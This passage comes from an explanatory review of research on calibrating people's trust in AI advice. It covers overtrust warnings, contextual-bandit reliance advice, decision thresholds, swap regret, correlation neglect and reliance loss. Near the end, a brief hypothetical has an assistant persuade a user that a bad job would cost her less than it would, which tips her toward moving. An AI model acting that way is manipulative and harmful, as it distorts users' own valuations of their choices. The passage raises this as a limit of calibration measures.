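The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. With adaptive arguments, people with low trust rejected 44% of its correct advice instead of 65%, and people with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong advice instead of 56%. Giving arguments on every question, regardless of the user's trust, helped less and sometimes made decisions worse.

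When trust was high, making participants wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance. The pause gave them time to consider the answer. When trust was low, showing participants a ten-second message that the AI was thinking didn't much reduce how often they rejected correct advice, and it didn't improve their decisions. The message only suggested that the AI had worked harder on the answer.

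These comparisons include only moments of low or high trust, and the interventions may have changed who had such moments. For example, if good arguments quickly restored some people's trust, the group whose trust stayed low would differ from the low-trust users in the comparison group. Srinivasan and Thomason measured reliance and accuracy, so better results don't necessarily mean that people's trust became better calibrated.

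A more basic problem is that high trust isn't always overtrust. Ben is right to trust the assistant's summaries at 95%, but with a threshold of 8 out of 10, the system would give him reasons to doubt every one of them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems could compare trust with the AI's trustworthiness instead. Such systems would also have to measure users' trust, which people may not want to report after every answer. The best attempt to estimate trust from the course of the interaction had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust participants reported.

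### Warnings about overtrust

The *CRiDiT* testbed compares estimates of the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in sessions totaling 144 recorded steps. If their estimated trust was too high, the testbed displayed a message advising them to check the output carefully because the system could make mistakes. If it was too low, the testbed displayed a message that the system generally performed well and that they could rely on it.

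When the testbed showed only the overtrust warning, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. It also stayed the same on 19 of the 29 steps where the testbed found no mismatch and showed no warning, so the warning had little if any visible effect. The estimate depended mostly on whether participants accepted the chatbot's outputs, so it may have missed smaller changes in what they thought.

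The testbed's starting estimates show what can go wrong when a system uses an overall success rate to decide whom to warn. The testbed set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a broad benchmark of academic knowledge. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.66, so all 15 sessions showed apparent undertrust before anyone had seen an answer. A lawyer who doubted the chatbot's citations would have received the same reassurance as someone who doubted its grammar, even if her doubts were justified.

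The warnings also couldn't single out risky outputs, because 72% of steps counted as overtrust or undertrust under the researchers' thresholds. The researchers set the lowest threshold for legal work because mistakes there are serious, but legal sessions triggered the fewest interventions, since their estimated gaps were smaller.

More specific interventions did better on the testbed's own measure. When researchers prompted the chatbot to correct a flawed answer while participants were overtrusting it, the gap between estimated trust and estimated trustworthiness narrowed all six times. But it narrowed because the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness rose, and participants' estimated trust also rose in three of those cases. Correcting the answer is useful but doesn't teach users when to expect a flawed one. Researchers also decided when to intervene and judged by hand how each event affected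 trustworthiness, so the study can't show how well an automatic version would work.

### Advice on when to rely

An assistant could also advise users case by case on whether to follow its answer. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a method that learns to do this from outcomes. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options based on the circumstances and adjusts its later choices in response to the rewards. Before each decision, the algorithm uses the features of the case and the answers from the person and the AI to estimate which answer would earn the highest reward. It then marks each of their answers as trustworthy if it matches that one.

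This method can distinguish between situations in which the same AI deserves different amounts of trust. Henrique and Santos applied three versions of it to data from earlier experiments on speed dating, the risk that defendants would break their release terms, and the diagnosis of colon growths. They report that rewards were 10% to 38% higher with the best version for each dataset.

In the colon data, 21 endoscopists had diagnosed lesions in 504 videos, first alone and then with an AI's advice. A correct diagnosis earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, so the highest possible score over 8,619 diagnoses was 8,619.

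| Whose answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 5,229 |
| Endoscopists with AI advice | 5,979 |
| AI alone | 6,303 |
| Best version of the method | 7,858 |
| Worst version of the method | 4,380 |

The best version did much better than either the doctors or the AI, which suggests that the available information could show when to rely on each. However, the worst version did worse than the doctors alone, and the ranking of the versions changed from one dataset to another. A hospital would need to find out which version worked for its own cases before using any of them. Each video appeared about 17 times on average, so the algorithm may partly have learned the answers for particular lesions, in which case it would do less well on new patients.

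The method also needs prompt and accurate feedback, which Henrique and Santos acknowledge is often unavailable. They assume in their calculations that people would always follow the algorithm's estimate, but no endoscopist ever saw its advice. Real users would have to decide how much to trust the advice, which, like the AI's answers, may be more reliable for some kinds of cases than for others.

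## Does trust that matches success rates lead to good decisions?

Trust tells a user how likely an output is to succeed, but whether to use the output also depends on what a success is worth and what a failure costs. Suppose each successful output the office uses gains it 3 points, each failed one loses it 7, and an unused output gains nothing. If an output succeeds with probability $p$, using it is worth on average

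$$3p - 7(1-p) = 10p - 7,$$

which is positive when $p$ is above 70%. With a gain of $g$ and a loss of $l$, the threshold is $l/(g+l)$. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so the threshold stays the same if both become ten times as large.

Ana trusts every output at 84%, so she uses all 100 and gains $84 \times 3 - 16 \times 7 = 140$ points. Ben uses only the 80 summaries and gains $76 \times 3 - 4 \times 7 = 200$. Ana gains 60 points less because she loses that many on the citations. Carla also uses everything and gains 140. Her trust in summaries is 80%, which is 15 percentage points too low but still above the threshold, so this error does no harm.

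The three users' results change with the stakes:

| Gain from a success | Loss from a failure | Threshold | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 236 | 236 | 236 |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 0 | 40 | −100 |

When failures do little harm, even a citation with a 40% chance of success is worth using, so all three use everything and Ben gains nothing from knowing which outputs are riskier. Ana and Ben also act alike when the threshold is above 95%, because neither uses anything. An error in trust affects a decision only if trust and the success rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

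The Brier score can be read as an average over all thresholds. If the gain and the loss always add up to one point and every threshold is equally likely, a user's average shortfall per output, compared with someone who knew every outcome in advance, is exactly half their Brier score. That is 0.043 points for Ben, 0.067 for Ana and 0.088 for Carla. Trust with a lower Brier score therefore leads to better results on average across many kinds of decision, even though it makes no difference to some of them.

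### What calibration guarantees

Calibration is linked exactly to good decisions through swap regret, which is how much a person could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as rejecting every output they accepted. According to *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Foster and Vohra observed in 1999 that predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them has swap regret, whatever their stakes.

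*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a calibrated forecast that gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is above 50% makes the right choice on 80% of days, and no other use of the forecast would do better. Carla isn't calibrated, so she must have swap regret at some stakes. In the bottom row of the table above, she uses the citations and rejects the summaries. If she did the opposite, she would gain 40 points instead of losing 100.

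Ana has no swap regret at any stakes, but she earns 60 points less than Ben at a threshold of 70%. The guarantee compares her only with people who know nothing except her 84%. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that calibration can fail once we consider other information available at the time of the decision. Ana has such information because she knows whether she asked for a citation.

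People who are only roughly calibrated have a weaker guarantee. If the payoffs of a decision span one point, swap regret per decision is at most twice the expected calibration error. Carla's error is 0.24, and the payoffs in the bottom row span 10 points, so her swap regret over 100 outputs is at most 480 points. Her actual regret is 140. The bound is loose, but it holds for any stakes, including ones not known in advance.

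Such a guarantee is hard to check from records when a user gives many slightly different numbers. With hindsight we could choose the best action separately for each number, so even a perfectly calibrated user would seem to have regret. Bairaktari and colleagues propose that decision makers round predictions to a suitable precision before acting, so that each level has enough outcomes to judge.

### The user's own success rate

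A user who doesn't use the system's output will often do the task themselves, but the calculation so far has valued that alternative at zero. If the user succeeds with probability $h$ and the gains and losses are the same, relying on the system is better when $10p - 7 > 10h - 7$, which simplifies to $p > h$. The sizes of the gain and loss no longer affect the decision, but the user needs to know two success rates instead of one.

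Effort can change which option is better. Suppose Ben gets 98% of summaries right when he writes them himself, but the effort of writing each one is as bad for him as losing 1 point. His own summaries are worth $9.8 - 7 - 1 = 1.8$ points each and the assistant's are worth $9.5 - 7 = 2.5$, so he should use the assistant even though he is more accurate.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tested whether people decide better when a system takes into account both the AI's success rate and the person's own. Participants predicted incomes from census data, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, with an AI that was right in 70% of cases. In a small preliminary study, people's confidence in their answers was unrelated to their accuracy, so the researchers estimated each person's chance of being right from that person's decision rules. They inferred the rules from 20 of the person's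 answers, let the person correct them, and calculated how often they gave the right answer in the ten most similar past cases.

The main experiment, with 293 people, compared three ways of using these estimates. The first showed the person's chance of being correct next to the AI's. The second asked for the person's answer first whenever the person was more likely than the AI to be correct. The third showed the AI's explanation without its recommendation in those cases.

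| | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% |
| People alone | 72% |
| AI's advice with its confidence | 72% |
| Both chances displayed | 76% |
| Person answers first when likelier to be right | 77% |
| AI's recommendation hidden when the person is likelier to be right | 75% |

The improvement over showing the AI's confidence alone was statistically significant only in the design where people answered first. That design also made people think before seeing advice, so the gain doesn't show that they had learned to compare success rates. When the system displayed the comparison directly, a quarter of participants said they ignored it.

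People and the AI also tended to be right in the same cases, which limited the accuracy any design could achieve. Without help, people were right in about 80% of the cases the AI got right. Since the AI was right in 70% of all cases and people in 72%, people were right and the AI wrong in about 16%. Someone who always knew whether to follow the AI or their own judgment would therefore have been right 86% of the time. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, the figure would have been 92%.

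### When errors coincide

The likelier party to be right on average isn't always the one to follow when the two disagree. Suppose Ben and the assistant each estimate the probability that a statement in a draft is correct, for 120 statements:

| Ben's estimate | Assistant's estimate | Statements | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 8 |

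Both are perfectly calibrated, since each gives 90% to 100 statements, of which 90 are true, and 40% to 20 statements, of which 8 are true. Either one alone, accepting only statements it rates above 50%, would judge 102 of the 120 correctly. Following whichever is more confident gets only 92 right, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision does worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. The one exception is that a rule can safely follow a calibrated party who is completely certain. The theorem doesn't imply that combining opinions usually fails. In the example, accepting a statement only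 when the two estimates match would give 118 correct judgements, but Ben could learn this only from past outcomes for each combination of estimates. Developers face the same problem when they try to align an AI's scores with users' confidence.

Users can also misjudge a claim when they and the assistant agree on its probability. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and an article Ben has read raises its probability to 70%. The assistant also puts it at 70%. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to $\tfrac{7}{3} \times \tfrac{7}{3} = \tfrac{49}{9}$, a probability of 84%. If the assistant is relying on the same article, the probability is still 70%. With a threshold of 80%, Ben should use the claim in the first case but not in the second.

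Psychologists and economists call the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker who makes it. She adds up the evidence in log odds,

$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A,$$

where $\ell_H$ is her own evidence, $\ell_A$ is the AI's, and $\beta$ is the weight she gives it. Kong and colleagues call $\beta$ trust, but it describes how she uses the AI's evidence rather than how often she expects it to be right. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If $\lambda$ is above $1 - \beta/2$, a sufficiently weak AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone.

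For example, suppose she is right 76% of the time on her own. If she gives full weight to an AI that is right 65% of the time and shares 90% of its evidence with her, her accuracy falls to 75%. Giving the AI less weight would reduce the harm, so ignoring some good evidence can partly make up for counting other evidence twice. But the loss here is only one percentage point, even with an extreme overlap.

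Kong and colleagues applied the model to data in which people answered multiple-choice questions, saw an answer from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter as much weight as they should have. At that weight, the AI could make people worse off only if more than 86% of its evidence overlapped with theirs. The estimated overlaps were 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting was probably a minor problem here.

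| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule for disagreements | 87.7% | 78.1% |

In the last row, a simulated rule replaces people's choices when they disagreed with the AI. It picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule gained 2.6 points with GPT-4o by following the AI in 92% of disagreements instead of 70%. With Llama, it lost 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that people could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not. People therefore still need to read a system's output, even when they have a good estimate of how often it succeeds.

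### Relying too much, or on the wrong outputs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI's advice from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers often find that most of the mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

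Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which a person takes the AI's answer. They compare the person's score, $B$, with three others:

- the baseline, $R_0$, which is the better of always following the AI and never following it;
- the benchmark, $R$, which is the score of someone who makes the best possible use of the available information;
- the constrained benchmark, $R_m$, which is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did.

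The total loss, $R - B$, splits into a reliance loss, $R - R_m$, and a discrimination loss, $R_m - B$. Guo and colleagues divide both by $R - R_0$, the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

Suppose Ben and the assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time, and Ben earns a point for each correct final answer. Sixty questions are about dates, where the assistant is right 80% of the time. Forty are about names, where it is right 25% of the time. Ben earns 58 points if he always follows the assistant and 42 if he never does, so the baseline is 58. If he follows it on dates and keeps his own answers on names, he earns $48 + 30 = 78$ points, which is the benchmark.

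Ben follows the assistant on 50 of the dates and 20 of the names, chosen without regard to who is right. He earns $40 + 2 + 5 + 15 = 62$ points. If he had still followed it 70 times but chosen better, he would have followed it on all 60 dates and only 10 names and earned 73 points. His reliance loss is $78 - 73 = 5$ points, or 25% of the possible gain, and his discrimination loss is $73 - 62 = 11$ points, or 55%. Most of his loss comes from following the assistant on the wrong questions.

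Correcting only how often a user follows the assistant could make their decisions worse. The best reliance level is 60% of disagreements, but a user who picked those disagreements at random would earn 51.6 points on average, less than by always following the assistant.

The two losses don't show what caused them. If Ana can't tell dates from names, and correctly believes that the assistant is right in 58% of disagreements, she will always follow it and earn 58 points. Nobody with a reliance level of 100% could earn more, so the method counts her whole loss of 20 points as reliance loss. But telling her to rely on the assistant less wouldn't help unless she also learned when not to follow it.

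Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because they led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was best, but this lowered their performance only slightly. They lost much more by following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because the AI was so much more accurate than people.

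The size of the discrimination loss depends on how finely the researchers sort the questions. In their main calculation, each case can form its own class, so the ideal decision maker in effect knows the outcomes in advance. Such narrow reference classes inflate the benchmark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation gives an upper limit on the loss, and they report that coarser groups led to the same conclusions.

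### Who decides what a good decision is?

All these calculations assume that we know what each outcome is worth. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call people's decisions bad unless they have told the participants what each outcome is worth. A decision problem needs a list of possible actions and states of the world, a rule that scores each combination, and enough information to estimate how likely each state is. Researchers should then compare people's decisions with the best ones they could have made from that information, rather than with the ones that happened to turn out right.

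In one example, participants in an experiment decide whether to book flights with advice from an AI that predicts delays. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time and see a confidence score for each prediction, but nobody tells them how common delays are. Suppose the AI flags 80% of delayed flights and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If half of all flights are late, 80% of its warnings are right. If one in ten is late, only 31% are right, because it correctly flags 8 flights in every 100 and wrongly flags 18. Unless the confidence score clearly gives the probability of a delay for each flight, even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell which warnings to heed, so researchers can't conclude that participants over-relied on the AI.

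Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their definition applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to find the best decision, and three of those did so in only some conditions. The others can still show that people were more accurate with one design than with another, but not that people made poor use of what they knew.

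Benk and Sokol agree that many studies leave the decision problem underspecified, but they object to specifying it because they think that turns it into a different, easier problem. They distinguish small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, where some are unknown or unknowable. Calibration needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, a stable standard, and a fixed set of options. An AI can change what users want, which changes the standard for judging its advice. Users may also have to work out what their options are, or decide whether to wait or ask somebody else instead of consulting an AI.

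Benk and Sokol argue that Guo and colleagues' framework works only once these questions are settled, and that Hullman and colleagues' standard excludes the decisions people care about most. Hullman and colleagues do allow research that describes how people approach an open-ended decision, as long as it doesn't grade them. Benk and Sokol want to grade such decisions by whether the process represented the person's goals well and used a suitable strategy. They concede that this is hard, since few people would call a hiker's choice a success if it ended in a head injury, even if the process was sound.

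### Advice on changing jobs

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to leave her job for one she has been offered. Her request contains several questions, and only some have a success rate that anyone could count:

| Question | What would count as success | Can successes be counted? |
|---|---|---|
| How much notice must I give? | The answer matches her contract and the law | Yes, by checking |
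| How likely am I to still be in the new job after two years? | People given a 70% chance stay 70% of the time | Yes, but only over many users and years |
| Would I be happier if I moved? | She is happier than she would have been if she had stayed | Not for individuals, though an experiment can measure the average effect |
| Should pay matter more to me than free time? | No agreed standard | No |
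| Do I have other options? | No complete list to compare with | No |

The question about happiness is the hardest to classify, because it has a true answer that nobody can observe. People who quit can't see how they would have felt if they had stayed, and they differ in other ways from people who didn't quit. Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, addressed this problem by inviting people who were struggling with a decision to decide by tossing a virtual coin. People tossed it 2,186 times for the question "Should I quit my job?" For important decisions, a toss in favor of change made people about 12 percentage points more likely to make the change. Six months later, quitting had a large positive effect on happiness among those whose choice depended on the coin. In the final version of the study, Levitt (2021) reports that people whose toss favored an important change were also more satisfied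 with their decisions.

The participants were mostly followers of Levitt's popular economics podcast and blog, and many didn't answer the later surveys. Even a perfect experiment of this kind wouldn't give a success rate for the advice to quit. An average gain of one point in happiness could mean that everybody gained a point, so the advice was right for everyone, or that half gained three and half lost one, so it was right for only half.

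Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a similar test on AI advice. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice. The figure was 65% among those who had discussed their careers. On average, people who had discussed a problem reported no better well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. However, a few weeks is too short to judge a new job, and the result doesn't show how often the advice was right.

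People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, which Luettgau and colleagues see as a possible sign of miscalibration. Higher stakes alone aren't a reason to follow advice less often, though. If the gain and the loss are both ten times as large, the advice needs the same chance of success to be worth following. It should need a higher chance if it is harder to reverse, because failure then does more harm relative to the benefit of success. But the researchers didn't know what participants stood to gain or lose, or how likely participants thought the advice was to work. This supports Hullman and colleagues' point that we can't call reliance bad without specifying the decision.

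Suppose the user decides that a job that suits her would be worth 3 points more than her present one, and a job that doesn't would be worth 7 less. She should then move only if the new job has more than a 70% chance of suiting her, so if the chance is 60%, she should stay. But the assistant may persuade her that a bad job would be only 3 points worse than her present one, because she could easily leave again. The threshold then drops to 50% and she should move, although the chance that the job will suit her is still 60%. Benk and Sokol think calibration leaves out questions like whether the assistant corrected a mistake or talked her into something.

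Someone deciding whether to change jobs can match her trust in an AI assistant to how often it is right about notice periods and, if she has other users' records, to how often it correctly predicts how long people stay in new jobs. But she can't use either rate to judge how much to trust its view of what she should want, or whether it has missed an option such as asking her present employer for shorter hours.
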